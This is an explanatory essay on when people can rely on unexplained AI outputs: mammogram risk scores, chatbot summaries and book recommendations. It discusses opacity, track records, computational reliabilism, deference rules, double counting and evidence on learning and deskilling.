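# Relying on AI recommendations, summaries and scans without seeing the reasoning

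## What the user sees and what is hidden

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often give people a result without the reasons or the computation that produced it. Such a result is an *unexplained output*. For example, an online shop ranks ten products, or a program summarizes a long document in a page or marks a spot on an X-ray. People regularly act on outputs like these, and they are often right to. Whether they are right in a given case depends on what the system was doing, what mistakes it can make, and which of those mistakes the user could have noticed.

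Three examples recur throughout. A radiologist in a breast-screening programme opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and sees a computer program's risk score of 10 out of 10 beside it. A town councillor who has to vote on a flood-defence scheme has a chatbot's one-page summary of a 90-page engineering report that she has not read. A man who wants to learn some statistics asks a chatbot which book to choose, and it names one.

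### Three kinds of output

The mammogram score comes from a *scan*, in which the system searches a large amount of material and flags items in it. A *summary* shortens a source. A *recommendation* ranks options for a person, even if the person sees only the top one, as with the single book. These categories describe the system's job, not its technology. The same chatbot can write the summary and name the book, and a clinic that reads its highest-scoring mammograms first is using a scan to rank them.

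| Output | What would make it right | The error the user cannot see | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan (the mammogram score) | It flags every true case and nothing else | A case it did not flag | The later history of the people it did not flag |
| Summary (the engineering report) | The source bears out every statement, and no point that matters to the user is missing | A point it left out | Someone who reads the whole source and knows what the user needs |
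| Recommendation (the book) | No available option would serve the person better | An option it never showed | The other options, and a standard for comparing them |

All three systems also make errors that come to light without anyone looking for them. If the program flags a healthy woman, the clinic calls her back and learns of the false alarm when further tests clear her. A tumour that both the program and the radiologist miss goes unnoticed until doctors diagnose it between screening rounds, when it is called an interval cancer. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, counted cancers diagnosed 60 to 729 days after the examination as interval cancers, so a clinic may have to wait two years to learn what its software missed.

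With both the book recommendation and the summary, flaws in what the system provides are easier to notice than what it leaves out. A reader can tell by the second chapter that a recommended book is bad, but never learns of the better one the chatbot didn't name. The councillor can check a doubtful sentence if someone gives her the report, but to find out what the summary omitted, she would have to read all 90 pages, which the summary was supposed to spare her. People who judge a system by their own experience are therefore judging it only on the mistakes they happen to notice.

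### How the systems turn input into output

A mammogram reaches the scanning software as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The software is a *classifier*, a model that assigns inputs to categories or gives them a score, and for images it is often a convolutional neural network. Such a network slides small grids of weights across the image and computes how closely the pixels at each position match the pattern in the weights. Further layers do the same to the results of earlier layers, and the last layer produces a score. Developers train the network on images whose outcome they know rather than writing the weights by hand. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the developers of Transpara 1.7, a commercial program for mammograms,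 used more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-confirmed cancers.

A system that ranks a shop's products or a social media feed usually starts by narrowing a huge catalogue to a shortlist. It then scores each candidate, often by estimating how likely this user is to click or buy, and shows the highest scorers. In one common design, training gives every user and every item a list of numbers, and the system calculates the score by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For a user with the numbers (0.9, 0.2), a thriller with (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and a cookbook with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27, so the thriller is ranked first. Real systems use far longer lists of unlabelled numbers, and no one has decided that the first one, for example, stands for a taste for suspense.

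Chatbots run on *language models*. The model splits the text it receives into words and word fragments, computes a probability for every fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its weights come from training on very large amounts of text, and then from further training that favours the kinds of answer people rate highly. When the councillor's chatbot wrote the summary, its input was the report plus a request to shorten it. When the other chatbot named a statistics book, its input may have been nothing but the man's question, perhaps with some search results. There need not have been any list of statistics books with a score against each. The title was a likely continuation of the conversation, and a differently worded question could have brought up another. (Some products also show a shortened account of the reasoning that the model generated before its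 answer.)

### What lies behind a single score

The 10 beside the mammogram comes from a series of steps, some of which are human decisions. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for Transpara. The program looks for microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium) and soft-tissue lesions in four standard views, two of each breast. It combines the findings into suspicious regions and gives each region a score from 1 to 100. It then uses a look-up table, which the company does not disclose, to convert the highest region score into an exam score from 1 to 10.

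*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the company sets the scale so that roughly a tenth of all examinations receive each score, with 1 to 7 counting as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated. A 10 therefore means that the examination is in the top tenth, though a user could easily take it to mean that cancer is nearly certain. Most women who score 10 do not have cancer. The company expects 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the elevated band, or about one in six, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*.

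Even the word "risk" is ambiguous here. Some programs score how suspicious the lesions in today's image look, while others, such as the publicly available model Mirai, estimate the chance of cancer over the next one to five years. Wang and colleagues compared models of both types and found that each did best at the job its developers had built it for, so a radiologist who mistakes one type of score for the other is using the tool for a job it does less well. The 10 in the running example is a score of how suspicious the lesions look.

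Someone also has to choose the cut-off above which a scan is flagged. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, the researchers ran Mirai on 114,229 earlier mammograms from their own records and set the cut-off for "high risk" at the top tenth, taking into account how many cases the clinic could handle. With more staff, they might have set it lower and flagged some of the women whose images got no flag.

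Alström and colleagues took X-rays of an artificial breast containing a mass that radiologists at their hospital considered highly suspicious. Five exposures at the same, clinically typical settings gave region scores from 33 to 56. At a somewhat lower exposure, five repeats ranged from 36 to 63, and the researchers note that the spread covered more than one risk category. They tested only one object with one version of one program, so the results may not generalise. But the radiologist sees one score from one exposure, with nothing to indicate how much a second exposure might have changed it.

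### Why the user cannot see the reasons

*Opacity* is the user's lack of access to how a system produced an output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the models. The three sources call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity, and a company could remove it at any time by publishing more. Transpara's look-up table and the details of its training data are trade secrets. Companies also choose what to show users about recommendation systems. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 labels, menus and notices from the mobile apps of six large social platforms, each telling users something about how the platform selects or moderates content. Of the 114 that dealt with recommendations, 10 appeared next to the recommended item. Only 8 led to a history,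 log or public record that a user could check the stated reason against, and 2 offered a way to contest the decision. Guo and Wei treat these counts as snapshots, since interfaces differ between accounts and regions, and they did not judge whether the stated reasons were true.

Publishing a model's files does little for a user who lacks the skill to read them. Anyone can download Mirai, but a radiologist who does not program would have to take a course or ask a colleague to understand the files.

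Complexity is harder to get around. A neural network can have millions of weights, and a developer with full access can print every one of them and every multiplication that led to the 10, but the printout still gives no reason that a person could weigh. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, supplied the standard vocabulary for this. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of being the person is. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and too many for any person or group to follow. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, applies the idea to image classifiers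 and other machine-learning systems. She points out that ordinary opacity does not usually worry scientists, because somebody on the team or in the wider community understands the instrument and can answer for it. Nobody can do this for an essentially opaque system, and its developers are in much the same position as its users.

How much this matters depends on what a user needs to know. Humphreys defines opacity by the "epistemically relevant" elements of a process, and he grants that these vary, since one mathematician may need to see a proof step that another would skip as trivial. The radiologist may not need to see the multiplications if she could learn which features of the image drove the score up. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits these cases better than a plain yes or no. For Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation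 AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot follow its steps in time to decide, so opacity depends on how much effort it takes to look and what one gains by it. He adds that human minds are often opaque to each other in this way. That seems right, and it means that opacity alone cannot be a sufficient objection to relying on something, because the same objection would rule out relying on a doctor's hunch.

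The user may also lack the material that the system worked on, and no explanation of the model would supply it. Even with a complete and readable explanation of how her chatbot writes summaries, the councillor would not know what is in chapter seven of the engineering report. The man with the statistics book has not seen the other books. The radiologist is better off because the mammogram is on her screen, and she can judge for herself the region the program marked without understanding the network. She may even have material that the program lacked. The version of Transpara in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* did not take a woman's earlier mammograms into account, whereas a radiologist can often check them to see whether a spot is new.

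### Reliance and trust

*Reliance* is acting on an output, while *trust* is an attitude towards its source. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, stresses the difference because answers to trust questionnaires poorly predict how well people use the advice. The councillor may distrust chatbots and still vote based on the summary because the meeting starts in ten minutes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system regardless of how they feel about it.

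Some philosophers distinguish trust from reliance more sharply. Koskinen takes up Annette Baier's view that someone who trusts can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. On that view, only an agent who can take responsibility can properly be trusted, so we can at most rely on software. Other philosophers defend less demanding notions of trust that extend to machines. The dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to act on an output, since they are deciding whether to rely on it either way.

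People can rely on AI too much or too little. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one example, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct outputs, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct flag. Older research on automation calls these misuse and disuse.

Experimenters measure overreliance and underreliance by asking people for a decision, showing them the AI's advice, and asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. A person who was wrong at first can switch to the AI's correct advice (correct reliance on the AI) or keep her answer (underreliance). A person who was right at first can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the AI's wrong advice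 (overreliance).

To illustrate the measure, suppose a radiologist reads a batch of mammograms, and in 30 of them her first decision is wrong and the program's is right. She switches in 18, so she accepted 60% of the good advice she needed. In another 10, her first decision is right and the program's is wrong. She keeps her decision in 6 and switches in 4, so she resisted 60% of the bad advice. She ends up with 18 − 4 = 14 more correct decisions than she would have made without the program. If she had followed it every time, she would have made 30 − 10 = 20 more.

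So her patients would have done better on average if she had always followed the advice, even though she would have overrelied in every case where overreliance was possible. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance. The definition they adopt requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, and someone who follows all advice is only complying. This standard is hard to meet when the output is unexplained, because the user needs something besides the advice to judge it by. The radiologist can check the advice against the image, but the councillor has only the page she was given.

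The measure also assumes that the person had her own answer before the advice arrived. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design. The councillor had no view of the report's contents until she read the summary, so there is no first decision to compare with her second. There may also be no correct answer against which to score the choice of a book. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance in such matters is harder to detect and may do more harm. A man who buys the book the chatbot named, likes it well enough and never looks at another may have relied too much on the chatbot, but an experiment with this design would not record it.

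## When a track record can stand in for reasons

Someone who cannot see how a system produced an output may still know how often the system has been right. A system's *track record* is its measured error rates on cases with known answers. If a mammogram program has done well on thousands of past examinations, the radiologist has some reason to take its score seriously, even though that reason has nothing to do with the particular patient. Philosophers disagree about how much such a reason can justify.

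### Computational reliabilism

The most developed defence of unexplained outputs is *computational reliabilism*, the view that a system's demonstrated reliability can justify believing its outputs without insight into its workings. Durán and Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), in response to the opacity that Humphreys had described. They started from the *process reliabilism* of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works to expect that.

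In Durán and Formanek's version, a person's belief in a statement is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine using an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right because a reliable program calculated it, and they don't have to follow the calculation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls the approach externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm.

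Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which needs random starting positions. If the random-number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results. Durán and Formanek therefore require anyone who calls a system reliable because it passed a test to have reasons to think the test is reliable too. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice it probably ends where nobody has serious doubts left, such as with a biopsy that settles whether a woman had cancer.

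They list four sources of evidence that a system is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy, one of which represents individual people while the other tracks movement between populations.
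- *A history of successes and failures* in building and using such systems.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak by itself because one expert's view may be idiosyncratic.

Later versions broaden the list. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, sort the evidence into technical performance, fit with scientific practice, and acceptance after open debate. Their example of the last is BenevolentAI, a machine-learning system for drug discovery that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. So even on this view, accuracy is only part of what makes a system reliable.

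Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that reliability comes in degrees and depends on the task and context. They also strengthen the claim by defining a person as justified in accepting an output *if and only if* the system is reliable for the task. Taken literally, this goes too far. If the councillor had checked every line of her summary against the engineering report, she would have good grounds for accepting it even if the chatbot were usually wrong. The definition suits people who have only the output to go on, as is usually the case when an output comes without an explanation.

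### Why its defenders don't ask for transparency

Durán and Jongsma argue that making the system explain itself instead would only move the problem. Suppose an opaque program classifies moles, and a second program explains how the first one did it, perhaps with a heatmap that highlights part of the image. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the heatmap reflects what the first program did. The second program may have left out variables that mattered and may be just as opaque as the first. A third program to explain the second would raise the same doubt.

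This is a good argument against taking explanations at face value, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Developers can test an explanation, for example by covering the highlighted region and seeing whether the classification changes. An explanation that passes many such tests has a track record too, and computational reliabilists can hardly object to relying on that. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability. Their regress also depends on a second program producing the explanation, so it has less force against a model simple enough for people to read directly.

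Durán and Pozzi also argue that knowing how a system reached an output doesn't guarantee that the output is right. They discuss a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", reportedly with about 95% accuracy. Learning that it relied on the curvature of the mouth would not give anyone a reason to believe its classifications. That seems right, but the example also counts against relying on the record alone. The 95% figure looks impressive until one learns about the mouths and naturally asks what was wrong with the test.

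### Medicine and the double standard

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, as the philosopher Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often so incomplete that it matters more to verify that a treatment works than to explain why.

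The comparison with drugs is fair up to a point, but a drug must go through a demanding process before it is accepted. Durán and Pozzi list controlled clinical tests, pilot studies, debate among scientists, and independent testing by regulators. An approved drug also remains the same molecule, whereas a software company can change its program overnight, and the old results may not hold for the new version. The medical argument therefore supports relying on opaque software that has gone through something like a drug trial, and whose developers repeat the relevant tests when they change it. It gives little support for relying on a chatbot that has never been tested on engineering reports.

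In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics hold machines to a stricter standard than human decision-makers. Durán and Jongsma draw on their work to reject the assumptions that medical AI has to be more transparent than a doctor and that anyone can effectively inspect a doctor's decisions. Patients generally accept the explanation a doctor gives after the fact, though they can't confirm that it describes her actual reasoning.

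The same track record may deserve less weight for a machine than for a person. People know a good deal about how other people go wrong, and use that knowledge to judge whether someone who did well on past cases will do well on the next. But image classifiers can fail in ways that no person would. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues printed a small, round, garish patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in the picture. No radiologist would make a mistake like that, so nobody would think to test her for it. It is therefore easier to defend holding machines to a stricter standard of testing than to a stricter standard of explanation.

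### A justified belief and a justified act

Even if a track record justifies believing an AI's output, critics point out that someone still has to decide what to do about it, and that reliability does not settle that decision. Durán and Jongsma agree. They describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Among doctors who accept its prediction, some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects.

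Suppose the program puts a baby's risk of infection at 20%, and everyone agrees that this is accurate. A doctor who thinks an untreated infection is ten times as bad as needless antibiotics compares 0.2 × 10 = 2 with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and treats the baby. A colleague who thinks it is only three times as bad compares 0.6 with 0.8 and waits. A better program could improve the risk estimate, but the doctors would still have to decide how to weigh the two harms.

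Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified act requires a justified belief but that the belief alone is not enough, and that doctors should discuss the output before acting on it. This approach works well when the program reports a probability, but less well when it reports only "high risk", because whoever set the cut-off has already weighed false alarms against missed cases. The doctor may then act on that person's values without noticing.

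### Who can judge the record

Most users can't assess a claim of reliability any better than they can assess the output. The councillor might read that her chatbot scored 92% on a test of summarization, but she doesn't know what was in the test or who marked it. According to Goldman's original theory, her belief is justified if the chatbot is in fact reliable, whether or not she can tell. But she has to decide before the vote whether to rely on it, so she needs evidence she can get.

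Experts have a milder version of the same difficulty. Durán and Pozzi concede that researchers seldom have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have may influence the verdict too much. They call this the "tyranny of the few" and say it is unclear how many indicators would prevent it.

One reply is to divide the work. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) sets the minimum for doctors as understanding the input data and its quality, and judging whether an output is reasonable given the diagnostic procedure. Doctors do not also have to be programmers, because somebody else can assess the technical evidence, as regulators do for drugs. This is a reasonable answer for the radiologist, who can see that a mammogram is blurred, and whose hospital can ask for test results before it buys the software. But the councillor cannot tell whether a summary is reasonable without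 knowing what the report says, and quite possibly nobody has assessed the chatbot for this purpose.

### Whether anyone can answer for the output

Koskinen's objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the error rates. She writes about science, where teams divide the work so finely that no member can vouch for the whole result. Scientists have to trust that their colleagues were competent and honest, and they support that trust with training, records and peer review. The same trust covers instruments. A doctor who relies on an MRI scanner without knowing how it works is trusting the engineers who do.

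An essentially opaque classifier has no such engineers behind it, and some of its sorting may amount to a value judgement that a person should answer for. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque software, but she objects that they do not distinguish trust from reliance and that they leave out responsibility.

The philosopher Uwe Peters disputed this in a commentary, and Koskinen answered that a researcher must be able, on request, to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that no human expert could fully meet such a demand either. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the amyloid plaques (protein deposits) and cite her training and past accuracy. Her colleagues accept this, even though something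 else in the image may have swayed her without her knowing. If trust required knowing everything that caused a judgement, no scientist could be trusted.

Peters adds that developers can be held responsible for how they choose the training data, attack the model to find its weaknesses, look for features that should not affect the result, and retrain it. If opacity excused them, they could use it to defend a bad product. He also thinks that responsibility and trust come in degrees, so research using opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than purely human research but still deserve enough.

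Peters argues persuasively that complete insight is too much to ask, but his position gives less support to relying on a track record alone than it may seem to. He explicitly denies having said that reliability is enough, and his conditions for trusting developers include explanations of the model's outputs that are understandable, consistent and sufficiently faithful to what the model did. Unlike the mammogram score, his neuroradiologist also offers a reason specific to the patient, the plaques, which a colleague can look for on the scan. Her training and past accuracy, by contrast, would support any diagnosis she made that day.

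A narrower kind of responsibility is still possible when nobody can explain an output. A hospital or manufacturer can answer for how it tested the program, where it allowed its use and when it withdrew it, even if nobody can say why this woman's mammogram got a 10. That would not satisfy Koskinen, who wants someone to answer for the classification itself. But it may be more useful to a person deciding whether to rely on the score, because it gives somebody the job of finding and correcting errors.

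### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The radiologist usually has her own opinion as well as the program's score. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two rules for how she should use the score. Under *preemptionism*, if the program is reliably better than she is, its score replaces her own reasons. Under the *total evidence* view, the score is one reason among others, though it may be a weighty one.

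The case for replacement rests on the track record. If the program is right more often than the radiologist, she risks exchanging a better answer for a worse one whenever she departs from the program's answer because of her own view. In the earlier example, always following the program would have gained her 20 correct decisions instead of 14.

Lange thinks the usual objections to replacing one's reasons with an expert's become stronger when the expert is a machine. Any authority can overlook something a layperson knows, but users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken everything into account. An opaque system also gives fewer signs that something is wrong, since it doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a struggling expert might. And a doctor who defers to an unexplained verdict gives up her own reasoning without being given any other.

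He therefore proposes that users defer to a proven system by default but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Outside these four situations the user defers, so in everyday use the rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The two differ in cases like this one. A woman's mammogram scores 10, and the program's mark lies exactly on the scar of an operation she had two years ago. Scar tissue can look like a tumour, and the program received only the images, whereas the radiologist has read about the operation in her notes.

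The manufacturer expects 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations scoring 10. Suppose the AI's mark falls on a known scar in 1 of those 167 cases and in 100 of the other 833 (the scar figures are invented). Of the 101 women with a mark on a known scar, 1 has cancer, so the risk for a woman in this group is about 1%, not 17%. If the clinic calls back everyone whose risk is above 3%, a radiologist who lets the score replace her own reasons will call this woman back, even though all the evidence together puts her risk below the threshold.

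Weighing all the evidence gives the better answer here, and it doesn't contradict the program's record. The 17% is an average over everyone who scores 10, with or without scars, and the radiologist knows that this woman belongs to a smaller group with a much lower risk. A preemptionist could reply that the program is an authority only on how the image looks, so the radiologist can still use what she knows about the operation. That gets the right result, but then the score no longer decides whether to call the woman back, which is what the clinic wanted to know.

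The radiologist's position would be weaker if she doubted the score because the spot looked smooth and round. The program analyzed the same pixels and still gave a 10. If she lowers the score for smoothness, she may be counting evidence the program has already counted, and a radiologist who does this often could well do worse than one who always follows the score.

Asking whether the radiologist or the program is more reliable doesn't settle a disagreement between them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the answer can change with the level at which a doctor and a system are compared. Suppose the program is right in 92 of 100 cases and the radiologist in 90. Ten of the 100 women have had breast surgery, and among them the program is right in 6 cases and the radiologist in 8. If the two disagree about a woman who has had breast surgery, the radiologist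 is more reliable on cases like hers, even though the program is more reliable overall.

### When the argument succeeds

A record can take the place of reasons only if it comes from cases like the one at hand. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The way people use the system matters too. Ferrario and colleagues argue that what a patient needs to know is how reliable the doctor and the program are when they work together, which neither one's separate record will tell her. (How to measure this is a matter for testing.)

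A track record also requires a settled standard for judging whether each answer was correct. A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer, though Durán and Jongsma note that doctors dispute some diagnoses and even whether certain illnesses exist. For the summary, the standard is only partly settled. Two careful readers would mostly agree on whether the engineering report supports each sentence, but they might disagree about which omissions matter to a councillor. There is hardly any standard for the statistics book, because the best choice depends on what the man already knows and how he likes to learn.

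The errors must be bearable, and a count of right and wrong answers does not show whether they are. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that calls every mammogram clear is useless even though it is right 99.4% of the time. Durán and Pozzi raise the related worry that a system can still be "reliable" by their definition after telling a cancer patient that she is healthy. If one program makes 50 errors in 10,000 examinations, all needless callbacks, and another makes 10, all missed cancers, the second has the better record. But anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than five times as bad as a needless callback should prefer the first. By contrast, the man can reasonably take the chatbot's book suggestion without any track record, because he would lose only some money and a few evenings on a poor choice.

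Finally, someone has to be answerable for the system's use. In the breast-screening programme, this can be the clinic, which can count the cancers the software missed and stop using it if there are too many. The councillor's chatbot has no such oversight unless her council has arranged it. If the summary left out a serious flaw in the flood defences, she will have to explain her vote, and it would not be enough to say that the chatbot had seemed reliable so far.

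## What users lose without the reasons

A user can be right to act on an unexplained output and still be worse off than someone who got the same output with reasons. The councillor has trouble defending her vote, and she has learned less about flood defences than she would have from reading the report. An explanation would repair some of these losses, but not those that come from letting the system do the work.

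### Combining the output with other evidence

Suppose a hospital program labels a patient "high risk" for a dangerous blood clot, and its manual defines "high risk" as an estimated chance of about 20%. The doctor knows that the patient had surgery three weeks ago, which makes clots more likely, but she doesn't know whether the program took the surgery into account.

If the program didn't take the recent surgery into account, she should raise her estimate. Of 100 patients with this label, 20 will have a clot and 80 won't. Suppose 40% of the first group and 10% of the second had recent surgery (these figures are invented). That makes 8 surgical patients in each group, so a patient with both the label and recent surgery has an 8 in 16 chance of a clot, or 50%. But if the program did take the surgery into account, the 20% already reflects it. Raising the estimate to 50% would then be *double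 counting*, or using the same evidence twice.

Mistakes in either direction can harm the patient. Suppose the doctor prescribes a blood thinner, which can cause bleeding, whenever the chance of a clot is above 30%. If she double counts the surgery, she gives the drug to someone who would be better off without it. If she wrongly assumes that the program took the surgery into account, she withholds the drug from someone with a 50% chance of a clot. If she thinks the program is as likely to have included the surgery as not, her best estimate is 35%, so she prescribes the drug whether or not it was included.

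In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult the program, an approach close to the total evidence view. But a doctor can only weigh the program's output properly if she knows which evidence it is already based on.

People may fail to combine a system's judgement with their own even when they can ask it questions. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez suggests that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctors could not readily tell when to accept the model's advice.

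The doctor may need much less than a full explanation to avoid double counting. A list of the program's inputs would often be enough, but not always. A program that never receives the surgical record may still receive a prescription for strong painkillers, and so count part of the surgery's effect indirectly. The right estimate would then lie between 20% and 50%, and to find it she would have to know how much the prescription had raised the score.

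### Understanding and learning

People may also think they understand a subject better than they do because a machine has handled it for them. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call mistakes of this kind *illusions of understanding* and describe three that AI tools could encourage among scientists:

- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is believing that one understands something more deeply than one does.
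- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is believing that one is exploring every testable hypothesis, when one is exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- The *illusion of objectivity* is believing that an AI tool has no standpoint or represents all of them, when it reflects those of its developers and training data.

The councillor could have similar illusions. She may be able to repeat that the flood wall has to be four metres high but not explain why three would be too low. She may assume that the three options in the summary are the only ones and that its emphasis on cost is neutral. Messeri and Crockett argue that more accurate models won't cure these illusions. In her case, even a summary with no errors could leave her with a false idea of how much she knows.

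Their article is an argument, and experiments on learning support only part of it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, looked the subject up with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote their advice. In the second, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a series of linked websites or a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI summaries.

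People who used the summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like what other participants wrote. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 independent evaluators, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

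These results are good evidence that summaries can lead people to engage less with a subject. They are weaker evidence of an illusion of understanding, since the people who used summaries also said they had learned less. To show that illusion, researchers would have to compare how well people think they understand something with their test scores. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study that comes closer. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement, but did worse on tests than a control group that studied in traditional ways.

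Hedrih also notes that Melumad and Yun's participants were paid whether or not their advice was good, so people with more at stake might behave differently. Later experiments, however, found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to the participants.

Other research finds that AI helps people learn. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025 tend to link language model use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomized trials of personalized learning aids, with 955 participants, and found an average gain in theoretical knowledge of about half a standard deviation. It rates the certainty of this result as very low. The trials varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a substantial loss of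 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether the AI output replaces the original material. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which people who watched a video with an AI-generated summary did better on an immediate test than people who watched it without one. Those given the summary also had the video. The councillor has only the summary, so her situation is closer to that of Melumad and Yun's participants.

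Explaining the chatbot would not give the councillor the missing material, and even a link to the report might not be enough. Melumad and Yun found that the differences persisted when the summaries came with web links. She would have to read some of the report and work out for herself how its parts fit together. By contrast, a reason could help the man who wants to learn statistics. If the chatbot mentioned that the book it recommended assumes no calculus, he would learn one thing to look for when comparing textbooks.

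### Losing a skill

Besides learning less about a subject, people who rely on AI may get worse at a task they could once do without it, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. AI programs can mark possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

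A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations.

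But the study doesn't establish that the AI caused the drop. Nobody assigned examinations at random to the two periods, so differences between the patients or some other change may have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences and still found an association. Sánchez treats the finding as an early warning and notes that it doesn't show whether any loss of skill would last.

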